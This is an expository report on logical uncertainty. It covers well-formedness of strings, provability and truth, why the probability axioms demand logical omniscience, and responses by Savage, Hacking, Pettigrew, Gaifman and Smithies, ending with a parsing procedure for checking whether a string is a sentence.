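# Logical uncertainty about whether a sentence is well-formed or true

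## Strings, sentences, proofs and probabilities

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from rules, axioms or programs that a reasoner already has. Someone who knows a method for computing the digits of π, but has never run it as far as the 87,653rd digit, is logically uncertain about that digit even though she lacks no fact about the outside world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs. A page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, also describes it as uncertainty about computations. Other terms for it include "deductive uncertainty", used in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017), and "logical non-omniscience", used in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017).

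Work on logical uncertainty draws on logic, which studies what follows from what, and on probability theory, which assigns numbers to uncertain claims. Someone assigning a probability to a string of symbols may doubt whether it is a sentence, whether it can be proved, or whether it is true. These doubts call for different methods, and a method that resolves one may not resolve the others.

### Formation rules

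A string is any finite sequence of symbols, whether or not it obeys a grammar. A formal language picks out some strings as well-formed by means of formation rules, which mention only the shapes and positions of symbols and never their meaning. A small language will do for most of what follows. Its letters p, q, r and so on stand for whole statements, and it has four rules:

1. Every letter is a formula.
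2. If A is a formula, so is ¬A ("not A").
3. If A and B are formulas, so are (A ∧ B), (A ∨ B) and (A → B), which one reads as "A and B", "A or B" and "if A then B".
4. Nothing else is a formula.

The string "(p → (q → p)" has two left parentheses and one right parenthesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves, for a richer language with rules of the same pattern, that every formula has equally many of each. The same proof works here because letters have no parentheses, rule 2 adds none, rule 3 adds one matched pair each time it is used, and rule 4 allows no other formulas. So the string is not a formula, and we can tell this without knowing what p and q mean. Adding a right parenthesis at the end would make it a formula.

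Counting parentheses can show that a string is not well-formed, but it can't show that a string is well-formed. The string ")p(" has one parenthesis of each kind, yet no rule produces it. A full check therefore has to take the string apart piece by piece, which computer scientists call parsing. Parentheses also prevent ambiguity. Without them, "p ∧ q ∨ r" could mean either ((p ∧ q) ∨ r) or (p ∧ (q ∨ r)). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves that, with them, each formula comes from the rules in exactly one way.

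Richer languages add variables, so some of their formulas are not sentences. A sentence is a well-formed string with no free variables. The formula "x is prime" is not a sentence because x is free, and it is neither true nor false until x is given a value. "For every x there is a prime larger than x" is a sentence because "for every x" binds the variable. The small language has no variables, so all its formulas are sentences.

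A sentence is well-formed by definition, so what people call "a sentence that may not be well-formed" is strictly a string that may not be a sentence. The rest of this report calls it a string.

### Proofs

A theory consists of axioms, which are sentences taken as given, and rules of inference for deriving further sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last sentence in the list is a theorem of the theory, and a sentence is refutable if its negation is a theorem. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers. It has a handful of axioms about counting, adding and multiplying, plus an induction scheme that yields one axiom for each formula with a free variable. There are therefore infinitely many axioms, but one can recognise them by a routine check.

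Some theorems need no axioms, only the rules of logic. Peirce's law, after the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is one of them:

(((p → q) → p) → p)

The string is well-formed, with two letters, three arrows and three matched pairs of parentheses. Few people seeing it for the first time can tell whether it is provable. The proof follows.

1. Assume ((p → q) → p).
2. Assume ¬p as well.
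3. Now add p for a moment. Together with ¬p it makes a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so q follows.
4. Since p led to q, we have (p → q), on the strength of the assumption ¬p.
5. Lines 1 and 4 together give p.
6. But p contradicts the assumption in line 2, so that assumption has to go. This gives ¬¬p, and from it p.
7. The assumption in line 1 has led to p, so (((p → q) → p) → p) holds with no assumptions left.

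Classical logic has a rule for inferring p from ¬¬p. Intuitionistic logic lacks this rule and does not prove Peirce's law, so "provable" always means "provable in a particular system".

### Truth

Truth depends on what the symbols mean, which logicians specify with an interpretation. In the small language, an interpretation assigns true or false to each letter. Peirce's law is true under every interpretation, and checking this is quicker than following the proof. An "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If p is true, the law is true because its second part is true. If p is false, then (p → q) is true whatever the value of q, so ((p → q) → p) is false, and the law is true because its first part is false.

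For arithmetic, the intended interpretation is the natural numbers, and truth can be much harder to determine. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) considers the 10^100th digit of π. The claim that this digit is a 7 translates into a long but well-formed sentence of arithmetic, which is either true or false. Yuan knows of nobody with the computing power to find out in a reasonable time, and expects most people to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. He points out that this is odd, because the digit is fixed and nothing random is happening. The probability also can't be justified by a theorem that the ten digits appear equally often in the long run, because mathematicians have not proved that for π.

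In this example, a candidate sentence is true exactly when it is provable. A complete step-by-step calculation of the digit amounts to a proof of one of the ten candidate sentences and a refutation of the other nine, and the reasoner lacks only the time to carry it out.

### Checking and searching

A question is decidable if some program answers it correctly for every input and always halts. Whether a string of the small language is well-formed is decidable, and so is whether a sentence of that language is provable. The provable sentences are exactly those that are true under every way of marking their letters true or false, so a program can check every case. A sentence with n letters has 2ⁿ cases, which is 1,024 for ten letters and about 10¹⁵ for fifty, so a decidable question may still take too long to answer in practice.

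The situation is worse for theories such as Peano arithmetic, where finding a proof is harder than checking one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, logicians require that a program can recognise a formal theory's axioms and check whether its rules are applied correctly. A program can therefore check whether any list of sentences is a proof. The philosopher Suber, in *Gödel's Proof*, warns against confusing this test with a test for being a theorem, which theories of this strength usually lack.

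A program can still search for a proof by generating every finite list of sentences, shortest first, and checking whether each one proves the sentence in question. It will eventually stop if the sentence is a theorem and run forever if it is not, but while it is running, no amount of elapsed time shows which will happen. Searching side by side for a proof of the sentence and a proof of its negation works for a theory that proves or refutes every sentence of its language, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, because one of the two searches must then succeed.

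By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent theory that includes enough elementary arithmetic, and whose axioms an algorithm can list, leaves some sentences of its own language neither provable nor refutable. A stronger theory of this kind may prove such a sentence, but it will leave others undecided.

### Probabilities for sentences

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The standard axioms say how a person's credences in different sentences must fit together. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives for languages like the small one above, a function P from sentences to numbers is a probability function if it meets these conditions:

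- P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
- If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
- If logic rules out that A and B are both true, P(A ∨ B) = P(A) + P(B).

A and ¬A exclude each other, and (A ∨ ¬A) is a logical truth, so P(A) + P(¬A) = 1. Logically equivalent sentences also get the same probability. If A and B are equivalent, then A excludes ¬B and (A ∨ ¬B) is a logical truth, so P(A) + P(¬B) = 1. Since P(B) + P(¬B) = 1 as well, P(A) = P(B).

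The truth values of A and B determine the truth value of (A ∧ B), but their probabilities do not determine its probability, so probabilities are not a finer-grained version of true and false. For one toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 1/2. Their conjunction has probability 0, but the conjunction of "heads" with itself has probability 1/2.

These axioms require everyone to give probability 1 to every logical truth, such as Peirce's law, even if they have never worked through the proof. This requirement is the source of the trouble with logical uncertainty, discussed in the next section.

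When a person learns something, the standard rule for revising credences is conditioning. On learning E, she replaces her old credence in each sentence A by

P(A | E) = P(A ∧ E) / P(E),

which requires that P(E) was not 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same step as a picture: the possibilities that E excludes drop to 0, and the rest adjust so that the total is 1 again. Under conditioning they all grow by the same factor.

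Suppose that a drawer holds a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides. Someone takes one out without looking, tosses it, and sees heads. Before the toss there were three possibilities with credence above 0:

| Possibility | Before the toss | After seeing heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, lands heads | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Fair coin, lands tails | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two-headed coin, lands heads | 1/2 | 2/3 |

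Her credence in heads was 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, so conditioning divides each surviving entry by 3/4. Her credence that she holds the two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second heads would raise it to 4/5.

This is an ordinary empirical update, and it is easy partly because the logic is simple. Anyone can see that a two-headed coin must land heads. With a complicated hypothesis, such as a model of the weather, it may take weeks of computing to learn how probable the hypothesis makes a given observation. The Alignment Forum page makes the general point that one has to know what a hypothesis implies to say how probable it makes some evidence.

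### A coin and a digit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between empirical and logical uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows which program the computer runs and wants to predict its output. She may be empirically uncertain because the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, or logically uncertain because she has not worked out what the program does, which might be to compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. In either case, she might well give each possible output a probability of 50%.

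She has to look to find out how the coin landed, because thinking can't tell her, and then condition on what she sees to get her new credences. She can make progress on the digit by thought alone, since her knowledge of the program already fixes the answer. Garrabrant and colleagues note that people usually have both kinds of doubt at once, because they are unsure both of how the world is and of what that implies.

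Observation can settle the digit as well as the coin, since she could read the digit off the output wire or look it up in a table. The logical case is different because she needs observation only for the coin.

Mathematical belief sometimes resembles empirical belief. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* quotes an example from Gödel, about the claim that for each n there is at least one digit other than 0 between the n-th and the n²-th digits of π. Gödel held that the probability of this claim converges towards 1 as one verifies it for larger and larger n. Each verification is pure calculation, yet confidence grows much as it does for an experimenter whose trials keep giving the same result. The logician George Boolos, commenting on the passage, asked how anyone would compute such probabilities.

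It is debatable whether logical uncertainty differs fundamentally from empirical uncertainty. The Alignment Forum page gives one reason to think it does. Ordinary probability relies on alternatives that are easy to picture, such as a coin that came up heads having come up tails, but it is hard to picture a world in which an odd digit of π is even. The same page concedes that, given the air currents and muscle movements of the toss, the coin could not have come up tails either. *Embedded Agency* observes that human mathematicians seem to have no more trouble reasoning under mathematical uncertainty than under empirical uncertainty. This is weak evidence for treating the two alike, since people can be good at something long before anyone has a theory of it. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* considers reducing logical uncertainty to physical uncertainty by defining "virtual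 information states", and also asks what to do if probability theory turns out not to suit deductive uncertainty in that way. The answer depends largely on whether the "possibility" that an odd digit is even can be used in calculations as the possibility of tails is.

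## Why standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience

Logical omniscience means being certain of every logical truth and equally confident in all logically equivalent sentences. Nobody meets this standard, but the probability axioms require it, as can be proved in a few lines.

One of the axioms gives every logical truth probability 1, and the previous section derived from the axioms that equivalent sentences get equal probabilities. A similar argument covers entailment. If A entails B, then B is equivalent to (A ∨ (¬A ∧ B)). The two halves of that sentence exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

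P(B) = P(A) + P(¬A ∧ B).

The last term can't be negative, so P(B) ≥ P(A). A person may therefore never be more confident of a claim than of something that follows from it, however long the derivation. Hosni and Landes (2023) list this condition alongside the other axioms in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, and acknowledge that this makes their list slightly redundant.

The requirement also affects beliefs about ordinary matters of fact. "It will rain tomorrow" is logically equivalent to "It will rain tomorrow, and Peirce's law holds". Someone who is 70% sure of rain and has doubts about Peirce's law will probably be less than 70% sure of the longer sentence, but this violates the axioms.

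Logical omniscience covers claims about the digits of π because the axioms of arithmetic entail them. Such a claim is not a truth of pure logic, since it depends on what the arithmetical symbols mean, but a calculation of the digit can be written out as a proof from finitely many axioms. Let K be the conjunction of those axioms and D the true claim about the digit. Someone who is certain of each axiom has to give K probability 1, and since K entails D, P(D) ≥ P(K) = 1. A little doubt about arithmetic makes hardly any difference, because a credence of 0.99 in K still requires a credence of at least 0.99 in D, which leaves at most 0.01 for the nine wrong digits together.

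### A constant in every state

Statisticians usually assign probabilities to sets instead of sentences. A probability space consists of a set Ω of states, a collection of subsets of Ω called events, and a function P that gives each event a probability, with P(Ω) = 1. Each state stands for one complete way things could be. A random variable assigns a number to each state. For a coin toss, it might assign 1 to states in which the coin lands heads and 0 to the others.

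The number π is also a function of this kind, but it takes the value 3.14159… in every state, so each of its digits is constant too. The event "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" contains all the states in which that digit is a 7, so it contains either every state or none. Its probability is therefore 1 or 0, and can't be the 1/10 that most people would give it. Two logically equivalent sentences correspond to the same set of states, so a measure space can't represent believing one more strongly than the other.

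The digit of π causes this problem because Ω contains no state in which the digit differs from its actual value, not because the digit is already settled. A coin that has landed under someone's hand is settled too, but Ω still contains states with heads and states with tails, so the coin is easy to handle. As Hosni and Landes report, the mathematician Émile Borel pointed out that it makes perfect sense to be uncertain about such a coin.

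One can build a space with ten states, one for each candidate digit, and give each state a probability of 1/10 without contradicting any theorem. Nine of these states are logically impossible, however, and whoever builds the space has to decide what else is true in them. If the space also has events for the steps of the calculation, then in each of those nine states either a step is wrong or correct steps lead to an incorrect result. Defenders and critics of logical omniscience disagree mainly about whether one may use such states.

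### Savage's digit of π

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the main founders of the theory of personal probability, raised the problem himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). In this theory, probabilities are the credences of a person whose preferences are consistent. Savage imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether any attempt to do so would lead to paradox.

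Suppose the prize for naming the right digit is 10 dollars. A guess has one chance in ten of being right and is worth about 1 dollar, so knowing the digit adds about 9 dollars. If the computer time costs 50 dollars, guessing is sensible. Standard probability theory can't represent this decision, because the person it describes is already certain of the digit and has nothing to gain from the computation.

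The philosopher Ian Hacking replied in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) that the difficulty was entirely general and concerned what follows from what as well as which sentences are logically true. The statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem before Savage. His *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) discusses degrees of belief in mathematical claims, which a person can change by thinking alone.

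*Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to find out whether Peirce's law is a logical truth. She understands the formula and starts to fill in the four rows of its table. It would be strange to call her irrational for being less than certain at the start, or for growing more confident with each row that comes out true, but she violates the probability axioms until she is certain.

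The problem is still open. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote in 2026 that standard Bayesianism treats everything as instantly accessible to the reasoner. He would like a more realistic model that assumes nothing about how the reasoner's mind stores information, but he doubts that there has to be one.

### Losing money in every world

Two arguments support keeping the axioms even though they clash so badly with common sense. One, devised by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, treats credences as betting prices. In Pettigrew's version, someone who is 70% confident of rain tomorrow is committed to paying any amount below 7 dollars for a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains, and to selling such a ticket for any amount above 7 dollars. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at a person's credences, that together lose her money in every world considered. According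 to the argument, credences that expose a person to a Dutch book are irrational, because she would do better in every one of those worlds by refusing all the bets.

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in Peirce's law and, for simplicity, will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the law is true for exactly 60 cents. The law is true in every logically possible world, so if she sells a ticket, she must pay out 1 dollar and loses 40 cents whatever happens.

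The same thing happens to someone who breaks the rule about entailment. Suppose A entails B, and her credence is 0.7 in A and 0.5 in B. She buys a ticket on A for 70 cents and sells a ticket on B for 50 cents, so she has spent 20 cents overall. If A is true, B is also true, so she collects a dollar on A and owes a dollar on B. If A is false, she collects nothing and may still owe a dollar on B.

Many philosophers have objected to Dutch book arguments, and Pettigrew says he presents this one because of its influence, without endorsing it. One worry is that people can have reasons to refuse a bet that are unrelated to how confident they are. The other argument avoids this worry because it doesn't involve money.

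### Needless inaccuracy

The philosopher James Joyce published the accuracy argument in 1998. It scores credences by their distance from the truth, where a true sentence counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Peirce's law is true in every logically possible world, so a credence of 0.6 in it has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 in all of them, while certainty has an error of 0. A person with credence 0.6 is therefore less accurate than she could have been, whichever world is actual.

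The person with credences 0.7 in A and 0.5 in B could instead hold both at 0.6. The table shows the result of her bets and compares the total squared error of the two pairs of credences.

| World | Result of the bets | Error of (0.7, 0.5) | Error of (0.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | loses 20 cents | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| A false, B true | loses 1.20 dollars | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| A false, B false | loses 20 cents | 0.74 | 0.72 |
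| A true, B false (impossible, since A entails B) | gains 80 cents | 0.34 | 0.52 |

In the three worlds that logic allows, she loses money and her original credences are less accurate than the alternative ones, but in the fourth world both results are reversed.

The argument depends on how one measures error. Pettigrew requires a measure to be strictly proper, which means that anyone with credence p in a sentence expects p to have a lower error than any other number. Squared error passes this test. From the standpoint of credence p, the expected error of a number x is

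p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when x = p. The plain distance from the truth fails the test. Its expected value is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, which for p = 0.6 comes to 0.6 − 0.2x and keeps falling until x reaches 1. With that measure, anyone who was 60% confident of rain would expect to be most accurate by claiming to be certain of it.

### De Finetti's theorem

Both arguments rest on a comparison that holds in every world of some set W. Each world in W assigns 1 or 0 to each sentence under discussion. De Finetti proved that credences avoid a Dutch book over W if and only if they are a weighted average of these assignments, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

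The example has two sentences, so we can draw each pair of credences as a point, with the credence in A first. The three logically possible worlds give the points (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Their weighted averages fill the triangle with those corners, which consists of all the points where the credence in B is at least as high as the credence in A. The point (0.7, 0.5) lies outside it.

A point inside the triangle is safe because its weights can be treated as probabilities for the worlds. At prices equal to the credences, every bet and every combination of bets then has an average result of 0, so the results can't all be losses. A point outside always allows a Dutch book, and the drawing shows which bets to use. The nearest point of the triangle to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.6). Moving from there to (0.7, 0.5) raises A by 0.1 and lowers B by 0.1, and the losing bets are to buy A and sell B in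 equal amounts. The nearest point is also the alternative that was more accurate in every possible world. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that the two tests always give the same result. For any measure of error that is continuous, strictly proper and added up sentence by sentence, some alternative has less error than a set of credences in every world of W exactly when the credences are not a weighted average of the assignments from W.

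De Finetti also proved that if W contains exactly the logically possible worlds, the weighted averages are exactly the functions that obey the probability axioms. Peirce's law has the value 1 in every such world, so every weighted average also gives it 1, and the reasoner must again be certain of it. If a reasoner is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, no program can compute credences for them that obey the probability axioms across all arithmetical sentences.

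Adding the fourth world from the table, where A is true and B is false, adds the corner (1, 0) and turns the triangle into the full square. The square includes (0.7, 0.5), so neither argument counts against those credences any longer. The mathematics of the two arguments therefore establishes logical omniscience only if one has already excluded impossible worlds. It also doesn't depend on classical logic in particular. Hosni and Landes credit Jeff Paris with showing that de Finetti's approach works for many other logics, each of which yields its own version of coherence.

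### Personally possible worlds

Hacking made this point about the Dutch book argument in 1967, and Pettigrew develops it for both arguments. The underlying principle is that it is irrational to choose one option when another is better in every relevant world. The result depends on which worlds are relevant, and Pettigrew tries different answers.

A bet can be rational even if it loses. If only the actual world counted, anyone who backed a losing horse would be irrational, since another bet would have done better.

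Suppose instead that all and only the metaphysically possible worlds count, the ways things could really have been. The civil rights activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture, so there is no metaphysically possible world in which Carmichael is a protégé of the organiser Ella Baker and Ture is not. But someone who has never heard of the name change can't rule this out, and it would be unfair to call her irrational for betting as though it might be true. Pettigrew thinks the logically possible worlds raise the same difficulty. Someone who hasn't reasoned for long enough may be unable to rule out a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes.

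In each case, someone better informed can see that the person is bound to do worse than she could, but she can't see this herself. Being rational, on Pettigrew's rough account, means doing the best one can with limited resources and from a limited perspective. The relevant worlds are therefore the personally possible ones, meaning those she has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. For example, seeing a goat rules out worlds with no goat there, and completing the truth table for Peirce's law rules out worlds where it is false.

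Pettigrew takes no view on what these worlds are made of and requires only that every sentence to which the reasoner gives a credence is either true or false in each of them. The truth values need not be logically consistent, so a personally possible world may make A and B true but their conjunction false. Under his norm, Personal Probabilism, credences should be a weighted average of the truth-value assignments from the reasoner's personally possible worlds.

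If the student has not ruled out worlds in which Peirce's law is false, selling the ticket for 60 cents no longer guarantees a loss, because in those worlds she keeps the money. Certainty is also no longer sure to be more accurate than a credence of 0.6, because in those worlds certainty has an error of 1 and the credence has an error of 0.36.

Pettigrew illustrates the norm with three sentences A, B and C, where C is in fact the disjunction (A ∨ B). At first the reasoner has not looked at their structure and knows of no connection between them, so all eight ways of assigning true or false to them are personally possible for her. The norm then allows any three credences, such as 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C.

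Then she learns that C is the disjunction of A and B. This rules out the three worlds in which C is false but A or B is true, and the one in which C is true but both are false. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as each of the other two and no higher than their sum. If she keeps her credences in A and B at 0.5 and 0.4, her credence in C must be between 0.5 and 0.9.

Later she learns that A and B exclude each other, which rules out the world in which both are true. In the three remaining worlds, C is true exactly when one of A and B is, so her credence in C must equal the sum of her credences in A and B, here 0.9. She has arrived at the additivity axiom by learning which sentences it applies to. Similarly, a reasoner who has ruled out every world in which a logical truth is false must be certain of it. The example doesn't settle how she should revise her old credences, since many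 sets of numbers satisfy the new constraints.

This account makes sense of the student and of Savage's gambler. It is also very permissive, because people who have thought least face the fewest constraints. And it doesn't stop the student from losing money, since a bookmaker who knows that Peirce's law is a logical truth can still take 40 cents from her every time she sells a ticket. But a bookmaker who has seen a covered coin can also win money from someone who gives even odds on it, and nobody thinks the person offering those odds is irrational.

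### Whether the weaker norm is empty

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, also considers the demand for omniscience too strong, but he doubts that norms like Pettigrew's demand anything at all. Personal Probabilism implies that people should be certain of whatever is true in all their personally possible worlds. Dogramaci objects that any proposition might be false as far as some person can tell, in which case her doubt would not be irrational and no one could ever violate the norm.

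Pettigrew answers that the objection confuses two claims. It may be true that no sentence is such that everyone must be certain of it. It does not follow that there is nobody who must be certain of anything. He uses himself as an example. He has taught logic many times, and has both derived the sentence

((p → q) → (¬q → ¬p))

in several proof systems and checked it with truth tables. He has therefore ruled out every world in which it is false, and the norm requires him to be certain of it, whatever it requires of other people.

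He also explains how he could break the norm. Ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate mental processes. The first normally causes the second, but the connection could fail and leave him with a credence of 0.5 in a sentence he has proved.

Pettigrew's answer shows that the norm can be violated, but his example of a violation is a malfunction. People usually criticize someone's reasoning because she missed a consequence that she should have noticed, and she does not violate the norm if she really did miss it. Pettigrew deals with such cases separately, by asking whether further thought would have been worth the effort.

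Much also depends on what it takes to rule out a world, which Pettigrew largely leaves open. He mentions the suggestion that reasoning rules out a world only if it is of a reliable kind. On that view, a muddled proof of a true theorem would not rule out any worlds, even if it made its author certain.

### A limited set of sentences

Haim Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) restricts the language and the logic instead of adding impossible worlds. The reasoner deals with a limited set of sentences, and one sentence follows from others only if it can be derived from them using only sentences in the set. Her credences must obey the probability axioms relative to this restricted logic.

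Suppose that the set contains some axioms of arithmetic, ten sentences that each give a possible value for Savage's digit, and the sentence "exactly one of these ten is true", but not the intermediate lines of the calculation. The reasoner then cannot derive the digit from the axioms within the set, so she may be certain of the axioms and still give each candidate probability 1/10. If the missing lines are added, she can derive the digit and must give the true candidate probability 1. The size of the set represents how much reasoning she can do. This approach has more structure than a bare list of personally possible worlds, because she must still respect every connection that she can derive within the set.

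Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012), raise a difficulty about what a bet on such a sentence pays. De Finetti's method treats a bet as a function that assigns a payment to each state, and assumes that the person setting the price knows this function.

Suppose the reasoner gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 to two logically equivalent sentences whose equivalence is not derivable within Gaifman's set. If a ticket pays a dollar when its sentence is true, the two tickets always pay the same, yet she would buy one for 70 cents and sell the other for 50. The tickets could be made into different bets by having each pay when the reasoner derives its sentence. The price would then measure her confidence that she will find a derivation, and this could be close to 0 for a true sentence with no short proof.

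A follower of Hacking can reply that the tickets pay on truth and that the reasoner doesn't yet know that their payments coincide. This reply is consistent, but it makes betting prices harder to interpret. In the standard theory, a person's betting price measures how likely she thinks an outcome is, assuming she understands the bet. If she is mistaken about what the bet amounts to, her price also reflects that mistake. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prefer to keep full coherence as the standard and measure how far a person falls short of it.

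The accuracy argument does not involve bets, so this objection does not apply to it directly. A related objection does, because we cannot score credences at an impossible world without first deciding which sentences are true there. Pettigrew settles this by stipulating that each sentence is either true or false in each world.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, holds that logical omniscience is a true description of how an ideally rational person would think, and that anyone who lacks it falls short of that ideal. He disagrees with people who treat it as a harmless falsehood in the theory of rationality, and he rejects the comparison with simplifying assumptions in ecology. Ecologists let the size of an animal population vary continuously, although animals come in whole numbers, because this makes the equations easier.

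This doesn't mean that Smithies would blame the student, because he distinguishes ideal standards of rationality from ordinary ones, which allow for human limitations and permit much logical ignorance. One objection is that nobody can be obliged to do something she is unable to do. Smithies agrees that people can't meet the ideal standard, but denies that a requirement of rationality has to be achievable. He argues that they can't meet it because no algorithm could generate all the logical truths. This is too strong for the standard logic of "every" and "some", where a program can list all the logical truths but can't always recognise that a sentence is not one of them. His point about human beings doesn't depend on this claim.

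The philosopher Richard Foley raises a harder objection. If knowing all of logic is an ideal that people can approach more or less closely, so is knowing all the empirical facts. Yet nobody thinks people are irrational for not knowing how many people are in the next room. Smithies accepts that he must explain the difference, and he defends what he calls the asymmetry thesis, that rationality requires omniscience and infallibility about logic but not about empirical matters.

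Smithies begins with Descartes' demon, who deceives a victim by making false things seem true. If the demon gives her illusions of tables and trees, Smithies thinks her beliefs are wrong but she is still rational. If the demon makes contradictions seem true, and makes it seem that a conjunction can be false when both its parts are true, he thinks her rationality is damaged too. He concedes that not everyone agrees. Michael Huemer holds that the victim could be massively wrong about logic and still be fully rational, while Timothy Williamson denies that she could be fully rational if she were massively wrong about the world around her.

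Smithies therefore adds an argument from David Christensen. Kelly knows that a grizzly bear cub is close by and that being close to one is dangerous, but she fails to connect these two facts. Cherry also knows about the danger, but doesn't know that there is a cub near Kelly. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, Kelly because she has reasoned badly and Cherry because she lacks a fact. Christensen argues that removing every failure like Kelly's leads, in the limit, to logical omniscience, whereas no amount of good reasoning would lead to omniscience about bears.

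The example is persuasive for a one-step inference, but it less clearly extends to Savage's digit, where the person who stops short has overlooked nothing that she could have noticed with reasonable effort. The argument depends on the assumption that missing a consequence 10^100 steps away is the same sort of lapse as Kelly's, only more excusable, which critics of omniscience deny. On Pettigrew's account, logical and empirical learning both shrink the set of personally possible worlds, and the asymmetry is absent for limited reasoners. He does accept logical omniscience for ideal agents with no limits on computation or storage, so he and Smithies disagree largely about what to ask of everyone else.

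Smithies explains the asymmetry by proposing that the two kinds of belief have different sources of justification. Experience justifies beliefs about the world, and because experience can mislead, a rational person can be wrong about the world. He claims that logical truths themselves justify belief in them. On his view, everyone already has a conclusive reason to believe Peirce's law, even people who have never thought about it. Working through the truth table gives the student no new justification and only enables her to use the justification she already had. He suspects that the same holds for other truths that people can know by thought alone, such as those of arithmetic, which would include facts about the digits of π.

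Assuming logical omniscience causes trouble when people have reason to doubt their own reasoning. Suppose a logician proves a theorem correctly, and a trustworthy doctor then tells her that she has taken a drug that makes most people make mistakes in their proofs without noticing. It seems sensible for her to become less confident until she can check the proof again. According to Smithies, the doctor's news doesn't weaken her justification for the theorem and can only prevent her from using it, so an ideally rational person would remain certain.

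Mattias Skipper objects to this in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*. He argues that even an infallible thinker would be dogmatic to ignore evidence that her logical beliefs were irrational. A logician who stayed certain after the doctor's warning would have to believe, without evidence, that she was one of the few the drug had spared. Skipper concludes that ideal rationality doesn't require omniscience, because requiring omniscience can conflict with requiring that one's beliefs be proportioned to the evidence.

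Even if Smithies is right about the ideal, his standard doesn't help someone who has to name a price for a bet on Savage's digit before she can compute it. It requires her to be certain of the right digit. If she knows only that exactly one of the ten digits is right, Pettigrew's norm allows her to give each a credence of 1/10. It also allows her to give 0.91 to the digit 3 and 0.01 to each of the others, because any ten credences that add up to 1 are a weighted average of her ten possibilities.

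## Checking whether a string is a sentence

The norms in the previous section apply to sentences, so someone given a string of symbols must first check whether it is a sentence. In most formal languages this is easy, but in some it is as hard as proving theorems.

### Taking a string apart

The four formation rules of the small language are recursive, which means that they build formulas out of smaller formulas. To check a string, one runs them backwards:

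1. If the string is a single letter, accept it.
2. If it begins with ¬, delete the ¬ and check the rest.
3. If it begins with a left parenthesis, read along it and count how many parentheses are open. The count must first return to 0 at the last symbol. Split the string at the first ∧, ∨ or → that occurs while the count is 1, drop the outer parentheses, and check both pieces.
4. In every other case, reject it.

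The procedure always ends, because each piece is shorter than the string it came from. Applied to Peirce's law, it makes three splits:

| String | Splits at | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| (((p → q) → p) → p) | the last arrow | ((p → q) → p) and p |
| ((p → q) → p) | the last arrow | (p → q) and p |
| (p → q) | its only arrow | p and q |

Only letters remain, so the string is a formula and, in this language, also a sentence. We can check this without considering whether the law is true or provable.

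Now delete the first symbol, which leaves

((p → q) → p) → p)

The count rises to 2, falls to 1 after q, and reaches 0 after the second p, with three symbols left. Only the rule for ∧, ∨ and → produces formulas that begin with a parenthesis, and in those formulas the first parenthesis closes at the very end. The check therefore fails at the ninth symbol. Deleting the final parenthesis as well gives ((p → q) → p) → p, which is how many textbooks print Peirce's law. This string is not well-formed under the four rules either, but it would be in a language with a rule for omitting outer parentheses.

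A program that keeps a stack of unfinished pieces can check a string in one pass, so its running time is proportional to the string's length. The same is true for the grammars of many programming languages. These grammars are context-free, meaning that the rules for building a piece don't depend on what surrounds it. For any fixed context-free grammar, standard algorithms take time at most proportional to the cube of the length. In languages with variables, the program must also track which variables are bound, which adds little work.

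People can still be unsure whether a string is a sentence of such a language. Someone may have seen a page of parentheses for only a second, or may have a string of a million symbols and no computer. But a short, finite computation would settle the question, and she can estimate from the string's length how long it will take.

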